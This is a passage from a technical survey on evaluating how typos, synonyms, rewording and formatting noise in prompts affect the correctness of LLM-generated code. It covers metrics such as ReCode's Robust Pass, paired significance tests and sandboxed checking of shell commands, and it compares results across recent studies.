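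| Change | Character edits | Character-edit ratio | Share of words changed | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pyhton" and "retruns" | 4 | 4/71 = 5.6% | 2/13 = 15.4% | Yes |
| "smallest" for "largest" | 4 | 4/71 = 5.6% | 1/13 = 7.7% | No |

The substitution gets the same score on one measure and a lower score on the other, so neither can show whether a prompt has kept its meaning. The scores also depend on how the measures are defined. Each swapped pair of letters counts as two edits here, but some versions of edit distance count a swap as one, which would halve the ratio for the typos to 2.8%. Yang and colleagues count only content words in their word measure, by which the typos change two words out of eight, or 25%.

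Embedding similarity may be an unreliable check on whether a noisy prompt kept its meaning, although Yang and colleagues treat high values as confirmation. In their results, typos on MBPP changed only 3.6% of the characters, yet the average similarity was 0.81, while whole paraphrases of HumanEval problems averaged 0.95. A few misspellings in a short sentence evidently change the embedding more than a complete rewording of a long problem does, even though a human reader would easily understand the misspelled sentence. The measure depends on spelling and perhaps length as well as meaning, so no single cut-off could separate prompts that kept their meaning from those that lost it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) uses the measure more modestly, generating five rewordings of each prompt and ordering them by cosine distance from the original. Someone still has to check that each rewording describes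 the same program.

Paul and colleagues don't fix a dose at all. For each task t, they generate many variants, sort them by distance from the original, and test the nearest first until the model fails. In their notation, the distance to failure is

Δ(t) = min { ‖x, t‖ : the model fails on x }

where ‖x, t‖ is the distance between variant x and the original. They also record how far the model got before it failed, because wording changes in steps and there may be no variant in between. Averaging both distances over the tasks gives a model's score, and higher is better. They used this to rank four older models, Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B.

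The result shows how far a user can stray from a working prompt before the code goes wrong, which is useful in practice. But it also depends more on the quality of the variants than a fixed-dose score does. Paul and colleagues require the variants to be valid, meaning that they represent the kind of use under test, and complete up to some distance. With a fixed dose, one broken prompt among a hundred shifts the score by at most one point. Here, one broken variant or unlucky output close to the original prompt ends the search for that task. If the variant was broken, the model gets a low score because of the experimenter's mistake.

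### Checking that the task is unchanged

The easiest check is to keep noise out of the parts where even a small slip changes the task. HumanEval's problem about distinct characters divides up like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example | May noise fall here? |
|---|---|---|
| Function line | `def count_distinct_characters(string: str) -> int:` | No, because the tests call the function by this name |
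| Description | "find out how many distinct characters" | Yes, subject to the checks below |
| Condition in the description | "(regardless of case)" | Only a misspelling that a reader can undo |
| Worked example | `count_distinct_characters('Jerry')` gives `4` | No, because a changed letter can make the answer wrong |

*Emergent retokenization symmetry* limits its HumanEval typos to the docstring. This protects the function signature, but HumanEval's worked examples are inside the docstring and need separate protection. So do literals, which are exact values such as `-1`, a file name or a quoted string that the program must print. Yang and colleagues list what a model should leave unchanged when it cleans up a noisy prompt, and the list is also useful for adding noise. It includes code, the names of variables, functions and classes, file paths, web addresses, version numbers and other numbers.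 For an agent, the test files should also stay unchanged. AgentPerturb leaves them untouched and writes its changes into a copy of the task.

A short script can then compare the protected parts of each pair character by character. It can also flag prompts that didn't change, typos that happen to spell another word, and any edit to a number, a negation or a word such as "before" or "least". Most flagged prompts will be fine, but they are the ones most worth rechecking.

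This protection leaves out some realistic errors, because real users do misspell function names and file paths. An experimenter can study those errors in a separate set, with the right answer for each agreed in advance.

The script can't judge the meaning of what remains, so Tran had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compare 313 pairs of texts. It judged the meaning unchanged in every pair with altered formatting, in 74% of those with word-level noise such as typos, dropped words and synonyms, and in 15% of those with changes meant to alter the content. The comparison also exposed two defects in the library. But the model accepted a pair in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which changes the expected answer from a name to a reason. A model can sort thousands of pairs into likely and doubtful ones, but people should read the doubtful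 ones and a random sample of the rest.

A reader who checks the noisy prompt "remove the item x" right after seeing the original, "remove the item after x", will tend to supply the missing "after" without noticing. It is safer to show the noisy prompt alone and ask what the program should return for a few inputs. Given the list [3, 5, 8] and x = 5, someone who reads "remove the item x" will answer [3, 8], while the benchmark expects [3, 5]. The mismatch shows that the noise changed the prompt's meaning, without asking the reader to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

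When there are too many prompts for this, a reference solver can check them first. The solver is a strong model, not one of those being evaluated, that tries each noisy prompt several times. If one of its programs passes the tests, the prompt probably still contains what a programmer needs, although a model that saw HumanEval in training may fill in a missing condition from memory.

Discarding every prompt that the solver fails would also remove prompts that are clear to a person but hard for models, which are the cases the experiment is meant to find. A failed prompt should instead go to a human reader who doesn't know how the tested models did on it. The same reader should then see the clean version, because if that is already ambiguous, the pair can't be used to measure the effect of the noise.

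## Scoring the results and ruling out chance

The experimenter runs a model on both the clean and noisy prompts and counts how many of its programs are correct in each case. The reported drop in correctness depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it, and part of the drop may be due to chance.

### Drops and flips

Suppose a model's pass@1 is P with the clean prompts and P′ with the noisy ones. There are two common ways to express the loss:

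- absolute robustness drop = P − P′, in percentage points
- relative robustness drop = (P − P′) / P

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the relative drop, which is the share of its original pass rate that a model loses, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A model that falls from 90% to 87% and one that falls from 10% to 7% both lose three points, but their relative drops are 3.3% and 30%. It helps to report the clean pass rate with either figure, because a relative drop alone can make the loss of a few problems look severe, while an absolute drop alone can hide that a weak model lost almost a third of its correct answers.

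Both formulas give a net result. If noise breaks b of the N problems and fixes c others, the absolute drop is (b − c)/N. The flip rate, which is the share of problems whose outcome changed, is (b + c)/N. In ReCode, one CodeGen model solved 38 HumanEval problems with the original descriptions and 41 with the descriptions in the past tense. Its flip rate corresponds to five changed outcomes, so the change of tense fixed four problems and broke one.

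A flip rate doesn't show whether results got better or worse, though, and it can miss a change in probability. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a model whose probability for an answer falls from 95% to 85%, which leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, a model might solve a coding problem on 95% of runs with the clean prompt and 85% with the noisy one, but a single run of each will usually show two passes.

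### ReCode's worst-case scores

Wang and colleagues built ReCode in 2022 to measure how well a model does when it must handle every version of a prompt. The abstract mentions over 30 kinds of change, but the paper lists 28, in four groups. For the two groups that alter code, the prompt also includes the first half of a correct solution. The last two columns give the average Robust Drop, a relative measure explained below.

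| Group | Examples | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (10 kinds) | neighbouring-key typos, swapped letters, stray capitals and spaces, synonyms, changed tense | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Function name (6) | `findCharLong` for `find_char_long`, typos, synonyms | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| Code syntax (6) | renamed variables, `while` loops for `for` loops, inserted code that never runs | 72.6% | 93.4% |
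| Code format (6) | tabs for spaces, blank lines, a line split in two | 43.3% | 45.7% |

They tested nine models: six versions of CodeGen (2, 6 and 16 billion parameters), two of InCoder (1 and 6 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). If a change involved random choices, they made s = 5 versions of each prompt. The models always picked the most probable token. Wang and colleagues defined three measures:

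- Robust Pass is the share of problems that the model solves in all s versions. With n outputs per version, let r be the number of positions i at which the i-th output is correct in every version. The general formula is then the average over problems of 1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k), which is the pass@k formula with r in place of c.
- Robust Drop is (pass@k − Robust Pass) / pass@k.
- Robust Relative, for one output per prompt, is the number of problems that flip in either direction, divided by N. A solved problem counts as broken if any of the s versions fails, and an unsolved one counts as fixed if any version passes.

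Researchers still use these measures, for instance in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026). They are easier to understand as numbers of problems. The largest Python-focused CodeGen model solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems with the original prompts. With neighbouring-key typos, it solved 31 in all five versions, a Robust Drop of 38%. Its Robust Relative was 20.1%, or 33 problems. Typos therefore made the model fail at least 19 of the 50 problems it had solved, and solve up to 14 of the 114 it hadn't.

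When Wang and colleagues score all ten changes to the description together, the same model solves only 21 problems, a drop of 58%. A problem counts as solved only if the model writes a correct program for all 38 prompts, because seven of the changes have five versions each and three have one. That is much harder than handling the one message a user types, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often a typo makes a program wrong.

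A worst-case score is also very sensitive to faulty prompts. A few bad prompts would change an average only slightly, but a problem fails Robust Pass if a single one misleads the model. Five annotators compared 150 altered prompts with the originals, and for 90% of them a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved. If only one prompt in fifty described a different task, and these were spread at random, more than half of the problems would have at least one among their 38 prompts.

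Wang and colleagues found that CodeGen had a higher Robust Pass than the other two families at the same size. Going from 2 to 16 billion parameters raised the Python-focused version's average Robust Pass from 17.4% to 21.7%, but it also raised its Robust Relative from 27.9% to 35.9%. They suggest that larger models may be overfitting. A simpler explanation is that a model that solves more problems has more correct answers that a changed prompt can break. That would also explain why GPT-J, which solved only 12% of HumanEval, had the lowest Robust Relative for changed descriptions. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript and found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

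ReCode is best known for finding that models are most sensitive to changes in code syntax. On HumanEval, almost all of this sensitivity comes from inserting code that never runs. That change alone cut the largest Python-focused model's score from 54.9% to 15.9%, as low as its score for the whole syntax group, while each of the other five syntax changes left it at 47% or higher. People don't add dead loops by accident, so this result is little evidence of how surface noise in a request affects models.

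### Repeating the clean prompt

A worst-case rate, which counts a problem as solved only if every run passes, falls as runs are added, even if the noise has no effect. If a model passes a problem on 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, five runs will all pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 50% per run, they will all pass 3% of the time. An experimenter who compares five noisy runs with one clean run will therefore find a large drop even if the noisy prompts are exact copies of the clean one. The control is to run the clean prompt five times too and score it the same way.

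In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), 26 models answered each statistics question 30 times with the original prompt and 30 times with an altered one. The differences in the number of correct answers centred near zero for every model. The alterations didn't consistently raise or lower scores, though they may have made individual questions easier or harder.

Many experimenters try to avoid this extra work by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to 0. The software should then always pick the most probable token, as in ReCode. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that this doesn't guarantee identical code. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) gave models the same buggy Java programs 13 times at temperature 0 and asked which lines were wrong. Depending on the model, between 42% and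 65% of the programs based on HumanEval got at least two different answers.

In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Mistral Medium wrote 50 different programs in 50 runs of a single Rust prompt at temperature 0, and only 31 compiled and passed the tests. Two independent runs with that pass rate would disagree about 47% of the time, so anyone comparing one run of a clean prompt with one run of a noisy prompt could easily mistake chance for the effect of a typo. Claude Opus 4.6 also varied, writing six different programs in ten runs, but all of them passed.

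Selecting prompts with large drops in pass rate still lets in some that dropped by chance. *CREME* (2025), a method for making code models more robust, uses only prompts on which the pass rate fell by at least 0.3, to exclude small random changes. But if both versions of a prompt have a true pass rate of 50% and each is run ten times, a drop that large will appear about 13% of the time. Prompts that dropped by chance will tend to do better on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. A fair test of a repair should therefore also rerun the unrepaired model on the selected prompts.

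Repeating the clean prompt shows how much the output varies with no edit, but a model may also react to any edit, even a trivial one. When Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing the edit of interest with a harmless one that changes a similar share of the tokens. For an emoticon at the end of a request, the harmless edit could be a short neutral ending such as "Thank you." If both edits break the same number of programs, there is no evidence that the emoticon itself caused the failures.

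### A paired test

Because each noisy prompt has a clean partner, the experimenter can compare results problem by problem. With one run of each, only the flips carry information about the difference. If noise made no difference, a flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often tosses would come out at least as unevenly as the b losses and c gains:

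p = 2 × Σᵢ C(b+c, i) / 2^(b+c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c (with a maximum of 1)

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 percentage points.

| Lost | Gained | Drop in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 15 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.00003 |
| 33 | 17 | 9.8 | 0.03 |

The same drop can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many problems flipped between pass and fail, which is another reason to publish the result for every pair. Even when a study reports only the totals, they can sometimes limit the range of possible p-values. In the study by Akli and colleagues, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.3% to 93.3% with typos and formatting errors, a net loss of five problems. It had failed only six problems with the clean prompts, so at most six can have flipped from fail to pass. If each score comes from one run per problem,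 p is between 0.06 and 0.33. With a missing constraint, the net loss was 16 problems, which puts p below 0.004 even in the least favourable case. The second loss is hard to put down to chance, but the first could well be due to chance, and single runs on 164 problems are too few to tell whether the typos and formatting errors did any harm.

Several runs per prompt give a more sensitive test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the paired differences on each question instead of the two overall scores. For problem i, let dᵢ be the pass rate with the clean prompt minus the pass rate with the noisy one. The average of the dᵢ is the absolute drop, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N, where N is the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, also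 offers a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen dᵢ and counts how often the new average is at least as large as the observed one.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025, by Sida Wang, who wasn't on the ReCode team) calculates how large a difference in scores must be to count as significant on HumanEval. For two typical models that each solve about half the problems, the difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if each prompt is run once and the results aren't paired by problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averages over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The threshold may be lower still for two versions of a prompt given to the same model, since their results should be more alike than those of two different models.

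Extra runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness, but not the uncertainty that comes from which 164 problems were chosen. Five typo versions of one problem don't count as five separate problems, because they share its difficulty. The simplest solution is to average their scores before calculating dᵢ.

The more kinds of noise a study tests, the more likely it is to find a false effect by chance. With 18 independent tests, the number of categories in NLPerturbator, the probability that at least one harmless category reaches p < 0.05 is about 60%. The strictest simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0028 here. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that handles both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

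### Deciding whether an output is correct

All these calculations depend on judging whether each program is correct. Unit tests are the best way to judge ordinary functions, but they only catch errors that their inputs trigger. Rabbi and colleagues show a Java program that should return the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. The program puts them into a hash set without sorting them. It passes the original test because the hash set happens to return small positive integers in ascending order, but it fails a stronger set of tests that includes negative numbers. If noise in a prompt makes a model leave out a sorting step, weak tests might not detect the error.

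Paul and colleagues strengthen the check by generating tests from both programs they compare and running each program on all the tests. Tests written for the correct program may miss an extra feature in the other program, but tests generated from the other program will probably cover it.

It is much easier to compare the text of two programs, or their syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its spacing. These comparisons are useful for measuring how much noise changes the output, but a program can change and still be correct. Claude Opus 4.6's six passing Rust programs, for example, differed in variable names, comments and organization. Changing a single character, such as writing `<` instead of `<=`, can be a serious mistake but barely affect a similarity score. Paul and colleagues measured how far programs were from a reference solution just before and just after a model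 went wrong. The failing program was usually further away, but sometimes closer.

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) accounts for randomness by sampling many outputs from both the original prompt and the altered one, then comparing the two groups by their similarity in meaning. This can show that the alteration changed the model's behaviour, but not whether it made the programs worse.

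A second language model can judge whether a program does what the request asks, which is useful when there are no tests. But the judge may miss a small difference, just as Tran's checking model accepted a question that asked for a reason instead of a name. Noise can also affect the judge, which may mark a program down because it sees an emoji in the request or copied into a comment. It is safer to give the judge the clean request, remove comments from the code and hide which prompt produced it. Researchers also need to check a sample of the verdicts against human judgments or tests, separately for clean and noisy prompts. Random mistakes at the same rate in both groups shrink a real difference, but a higher error rate in one group can create a difference where none exists.

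The most direct way to check a shell command is to run it. The experimenter puts known files in a disposable environment (such as a container with no network access), runs one command, and compares the remaining files with those the reference command leaves. Suppose the request is "delete the .tmp files in this folder ~". The folder contains `a.tmp`, `b.tmp` and `notes.txt`, and the home directory, which is elsewhere, contains `keep.txt`.

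| Command | Files left | Same result as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm *.tmp` (reference) | `notes.txt`, `keep.txt` | |
| `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` | `notes.txt`, `keep.txt` | Yes |
| `rm * .tmp` | `keep.txt` | No |
| `rm *.tmp ~/*` | `notes.txt` | No |

The comparison accepts the second command, even though its text is very different from the reference, and rejects the last two. Without the file in the home directory, the last command would pass. The starting files can also hide smaller differences. `find` also searches subfolders, so it would delete a `.tmp` file there that the reference command leaves alone. Each command should therefore run from several starting states, with a fresh copy every time.

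Comparing names and contents is enough for this example, but other tasks require checking file permissions, printed output or running processes. The accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' confusion ratio likewise depends on recognizing different commands that do the same thing.

### Distance to the first failure

Paul and colleagues measure micro operational robustness by the distance to failure described earlier, not by a pass rate. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, they apply this measure to 900 Java tasks. They vary each task description by replacing up to five words at a time, each with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors based on which words occur together. This gives an average of 236 variants per task. They leave out spelling errors because software could correct those first, so the results concern word choice, not typos.

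On average, the models' code went wrong after two or three words were replaced by their second or third nearest neighbours. Failures came sooner for tasks whose solutions have more branches, and for advanced topics such as multi-threading. When Paul and colleagues measured distance with a language model, RoBERTa, Gemini Pro 1.0 was significantly more robust than the other three models. With the other nine measures, its only significant lead was over Llama 2, on one measure.

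Many of the variants change the meaning of the request. One description asks for a program "to replace a specified character with another character". Its variants include "replace a specified protagonist while another character", because "protagonist" is close in meaning to "character" in ordinary English. Paul and colleagues allow such sentences because users also choose wrong words. That may be true, but a programmer could not be expected to write the same program from them.

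The definition of failure is also a problem. A variant fails if its program behaves differently from the program the model wrote for the original description, even when the original program was wrong and the new one is correct.

Each prompt also gets only one run, and the models needed an average of 14 or 15 queries per task. A model unaffected by wording would also fail after about 14 variants if it wrote a functionally different program on 7% of repeat runs. Running the original description repeatedly until the program's behaviour changes would show how much of the measured distance is due to chance.

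## How much typos cost current models

Two studies from 2026 differ on how much typos matter. When Yang and colleagues added keyboard typos to HumanEval prompts, GPT-5's pass@1 fell from 97.6% to 87.8%. Akli and colleagues gave ten models prompts with typos and formatting errors, and called the effect negligible. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. That model's score fell 11.6 points in one study and rose 1.2 in the other.

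Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the prompts. Yang and colleagues garbled much more of each prompt, and they may also have garbled function names that the tests rely on.

### Many typos in each prompt

Yang and colleagues made three noisy versions of each benchmark: one with keyboard typos, one with words automatically replaced by synonyms, and one reworded by a large Qwen model. These are the pass@1 scores on HumanEval, in percent.

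| Model | Clean | Typos | Synonyms | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 64.0 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.7 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.5 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 94.5 | 82.3 | 87.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.7 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.7 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
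| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 |

Every model solved fewer problems when the prompts had typos. GPT-5 fell from 160 to 144, GPT-5-Codex from 160 to 148 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 161 to 156. If each score comes from one run per problem, a paired test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's drop (p below 0.002 even in the least favourable case) but could explain Claude's (p between 0.06 and 0.23).

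The six open models were also tested on two other benchmarks, LeetCode-Bench (180 exercises from the programming site LeetCode) and 500 problems from MBPP. The arrows go from the clean score to the score with typos.

| Model | LeetCode-Bench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 5.6 → 3.3 | 47.4 → 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 19.4 → 16.1 | 64.0 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 75.0 → 63.9 | 81.2 → 80.0 |
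| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 65.6 → 64.4 | 78.2 → 77.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.6 → 56.7 | 82.6 → 82.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.8 → 72.8 | 76.2 → 61.0 |

Typos lowered these six models' scores by an average of 12.7 points on HumanEval, 5.3 on LeetCode-Bench and 4.1 on MBPP. The MBPP average is mostly due to Qwen3-235B, which lost 15.2 points, while the other five lost an average of 1.9. Even on MBPP's clean prompts, Qwen3-235B did worse than the two smaller Qwen3 models, which it beat on the other two benchmarks. Something other than the typos, such as the format of its answers, may have interfered with the MBPP scoring.

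The effect of typos also seems to depend on the programming language. Typos lowered DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's score by 11.0 points on the original Python version of HumanEval, but by only 4.3 on a C++ version and 3.1 on a JavaScript version. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is a reason not to treat the Python figure as the general effect of typos, even for one model.

### One kind of error in each prompt

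Akli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write their noisy prompts, each with one of four kinds of error: a typo, a broken bracket or colon, altered spacing, or a badly formatted example. They ran each model once per prompt at temperature 0. This table shows pass@1 with clean prompts, then with noisy ones.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.2 → 37.2 | 33.3 → 33.7 | 8.1 → 7.8 |
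| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6 → 68.9 | 44.1 → 43.5 | 16.3 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.3 → 81.7 | 50.1 → 49.0 | 20.5 → 20.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9 → 62.8 | 42.1 → 42.1 | 6.8 → 7.6 |
| Codestral-22B | 72.6 → 70.7 | 47.6 → 47.7 | 23.0 → 22.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2 → 50.0 | 37.9 → 36.3 | 13.6 → 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0 → 73.8 | 47.0 → 46.4 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4 → 86.6 | 51.6 → 51.4 | 32.0 → 31.2 |
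| GPT-5-mini | 96.3 → 93.3 | 49.7 → 49.5 | 52.5 → 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 53.0 → 53.5 | 51.1 → 50.7 |

The largest loss is 3.7 points, and several models did slightly better with the noisy prompts. Changes to the content of the request did much more harm. Averaged over the ten models, the losses in percentage points were:

| Change | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
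| Typo or formatting error | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Vague wording | 7.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Missing constraint | 11.8 | 7.9 | 0.9 |

On HumanEval, leaving out a constraint lowered scores by 7.9 to 15.3 points, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points, so even a strong model can't reliably make up for a missing constraint.

Akli and colleagues group typos with formatting errors, so their results don't include a separate figure for typos. If only half of the noisy HumanEval prompts contained a typo and the other errors did no harm, a typo would lower the score by about two points on average instead of one. That is still far less than the 12.7 points that the open models lost in the study by Yang and colleagues.

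The MBPP scores are harder to interpret because even Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 53.0% of the clean problems, and a typo can't make a model fail a problem it already fails. Some of the clean prompts are also incomplete. One asks for a function to filter a dictionary by its values but doesn't give the condition.

*RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies the distinction between noise and missing content to longer tasks. It varies the information in a request separately from its writing style.

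### How badly the typos damaged the prompts

Yang and colleagues measured how much their typos changed each benchmark's prompts. The last column is the average loss of the six open models.

| Benchmark | Characters edited | Content words changed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 13.2% | 35.3% | 12.7 |
| LeetCode-Bench | 6.2% | 28.1% | 5.3 |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 9.5% | 4.1 (1.9 without Qwen3-235B) |

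Models lost more points on the benchmarks where typos damaged the prompts more. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of damage, but it is consistent with the comparison between the two studies.

The misspelling "ascdcending" in the MBPP example from Akli and colleagues adds two characters to a 92-character sentence (2.2%) and changes one of its 18 words. If that example is typical, their MBPP prompts contain nearly as much noise as those of Yang and colleagues. The two studies' results are also closer on MBPP than on HumanEval. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the gap between the studies is 12.8 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on MBPP. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the other model in both studies, it is 15.2 points on HumanEval and 3.4 on MBPP.

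The typos in the two studies also look different. Yang and colleagues used the keyboard-typo tool from nlpaug, a Python library that adds noise to text. By default, it picks 30% of the words, up to ten, and replaces about 30% of the characters in each. It skips words shorter than four characters. The replacements can be lowercase letters, capitals, digits or punctuation.

Yang and colleagues don't give their settings, but their example prompts contain heavily garbled words. In one HumanEval prompt, "other" becomes "9tjer". A LeetCode prompt has at least 15 garbled words, including ",eng^h" for "length" and "cQnBot" for "cannot". That is more than the tool's default maximum of ten, so they must have changed the settings or run it on parts of the prompt separately.

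Few people type like this, and most respondents in the NLPerturbator survey rejected such random characters as unrealistic. Experiments with scrambled words by Wei and colleagues suggest that models also have more trouble recovering a word when several of its letters are damaged. The lighter keyboard typos in NLPerturbator lowered the HumanEval scores of six older models by less than two points on average.

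Combining typos with other changes to a prompt's wording can do more harm than typos alone. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved 53.0% of HumanEval problems when the prompts contained typos, 47.5% with typos and synonyms, and 47.0% with typos, synonyms and rewording.

### Garbled function names and other broken prompts

In the LeetCode example, the typo tool also damaged code. It changed the name of the unfinished method at the end of the prompt from `minimumArrayLength` to `m*nimuKAGrayLebg%h`. This isn't a valid Python name, and a model that shortened it to a valid one would still fail tests that call the method by its original name. In the worked example, the tool changed the input variable `nums` to `GumE` but left the numbers unchanged.

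nlpaug lets users list words that the tool should skip, but it doesn't protect code by default, and Yang and colleagues don't mention any such protection. If the tool garbled function names in HumanEval as often as other content words, about 58 of the 164 prompts would have a wrong name. The largest loss from typos on HumanEval was 31 problems, for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so wrong names could in principle account for all the losses.

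Models can repair typos in names too. In the LeetCode example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B restored `minimumArrayLength` correctly, perhaps because it knew the exercise, but it got the algorithm wrong. The task is to shorten a list by repeatedly replacing two numbers with the remainder of dividing one by the other. If any number isn't a multiple of the smallest, the list can shrink to a single number, and the program written from the clean prompt correctly returns 1. The program written from the prompt with typos returns the number of times the smallest number appears. For the list [2, 2, 3], it returns 2 instead of 1.

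*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* puts typos only in the docstring, so the function name stays intact, and changes one letter in each token it selects. Running GPT-5 on prompts like these would show how much of its 9.8-point loss remains without typos in the function name. The error messages from the original runs could also help identify failures caused by a misspelled function name, since Python raises a name error when a test calls a function that doesn't exist.

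One example from Akli and colleagues also changes a name in the code, but only a parameter name. It misspells `delimeter` as `delimter` in both the function signature and the description. This does no harm as long as the tests pass arguments by position.

The synonyms in the other study can also break prompts. In Yang and colleagues' example, a LeetCode problem about houses and streets, "house 2" becomes "sign of the zodiac 2", and the parameter `y` becomes "atomic number 39" because Y is the chemical symbol for yttrium. Performance losses on prompts like this don't show how a model copes with ordinary differences in vocabulary.

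There is another reason to be cautious about the scores for reworded prompts. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-Next-80B solved 150, 155 and 152 HumanEval problems with the clean prompts, but 114 each with the reworded ones. The identical scores suggest that all three models failed on the same 50 or so prompts for the same reason. The reworded tasks still seem to be solvable, since GPT-5-Codex solved 160 problems with both the clean and the reworded prompts, assuming it received the same prompts as the other three.

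The Qwen models may have done worse because the rewording removed code they needed to copy, such as the import lines at the top, while the closed models supplied it themselves. Publishing which problems each model failed would help to find the cause. Until someone does, the drops of 22 to 25 points for these three models are poor evidence that rewording a request makes code worse.

### Whether chance or short descriptions could explain the losses

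Both studies mostly rely on one output per prompt, but Yang and colleagues also sampled 32 programs per HumanEval problem from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, apparently after letting the model try to correct the altered prompts. On average, 55.1% of the programs passed with clean prompts and 44.9% with typos. This drop of about ten points is close to the 11 points in the main results, so a few unlucky outputs can't explain the loss from typos. With reworded prompts, 55.8% passed, so the model's 7.9-point loss from rewording in the main results did not reappear here.

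The check covers only the weakest model tested, and repeated sampling can't correct for faulty prompts. If a garbled name makes the model fail, the model may fail in all 32 attempts.

Akli and colleagues suggest that detailed task descriptions protect models from noise. They say that none of their changes had much effect on LiveCodeBench results, because its problems include worked examples from which a model can infer the task. This makes sense when a constraint is missing from the description, since an example may still show it.

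The evidence is weaker for typos. Many of the ten models solved few LiveCodeBench problems even with clean prompts, so they had few percentage points to lose. Here are the same average losses as a share of the clean scores:

| Change | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Typo or formatting error | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Missing constraint | 16.1% | 3.8% |

By this measure, LiveCodeBench still protects models well against missing constraints, but not against typos and formatting errors. GPT-5-mini is also an exception to the claim of near immunity. It lost 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench when a constraint was missing, or about 42 of the benchmark's 1,055 problems, although Akli and colleagues write that no score on this benchmark changed by more than two points.

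LeetCode-Bench also has detailed descriptions and worked examples, but typos in its prompts still lower the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-235B by at least ten points each. Examples are less useful when typos also damage the names and formulas that explain them.

### What happens as typos accumulate

Varying the amount of altered text on the same tasks is a better way to study its effect. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) did this on 62 programming tasks with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, raising the share of altered text in steps from 0% to 100%. At each step, the study generated five programs at temperature 0 and compared each with five programs from the clean prompt, for 25 pairs.

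The similarity score compares two programs' syntax trees, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). As typos were added, the average score fell quickly until about 60% of the characters were wrong, then levelled off at around 0.3. The prompts were unreadable by that point, so 0.3 is roughly the similarity to expect when a model has little idea what the user wants.

Synonyms changed the programs less than typos did. Similarity dropped when 10% of the words were replaced, then declined slowly. At the highest rates, it was still above 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and just below 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Paraphrases also caused an early drop and then little change.

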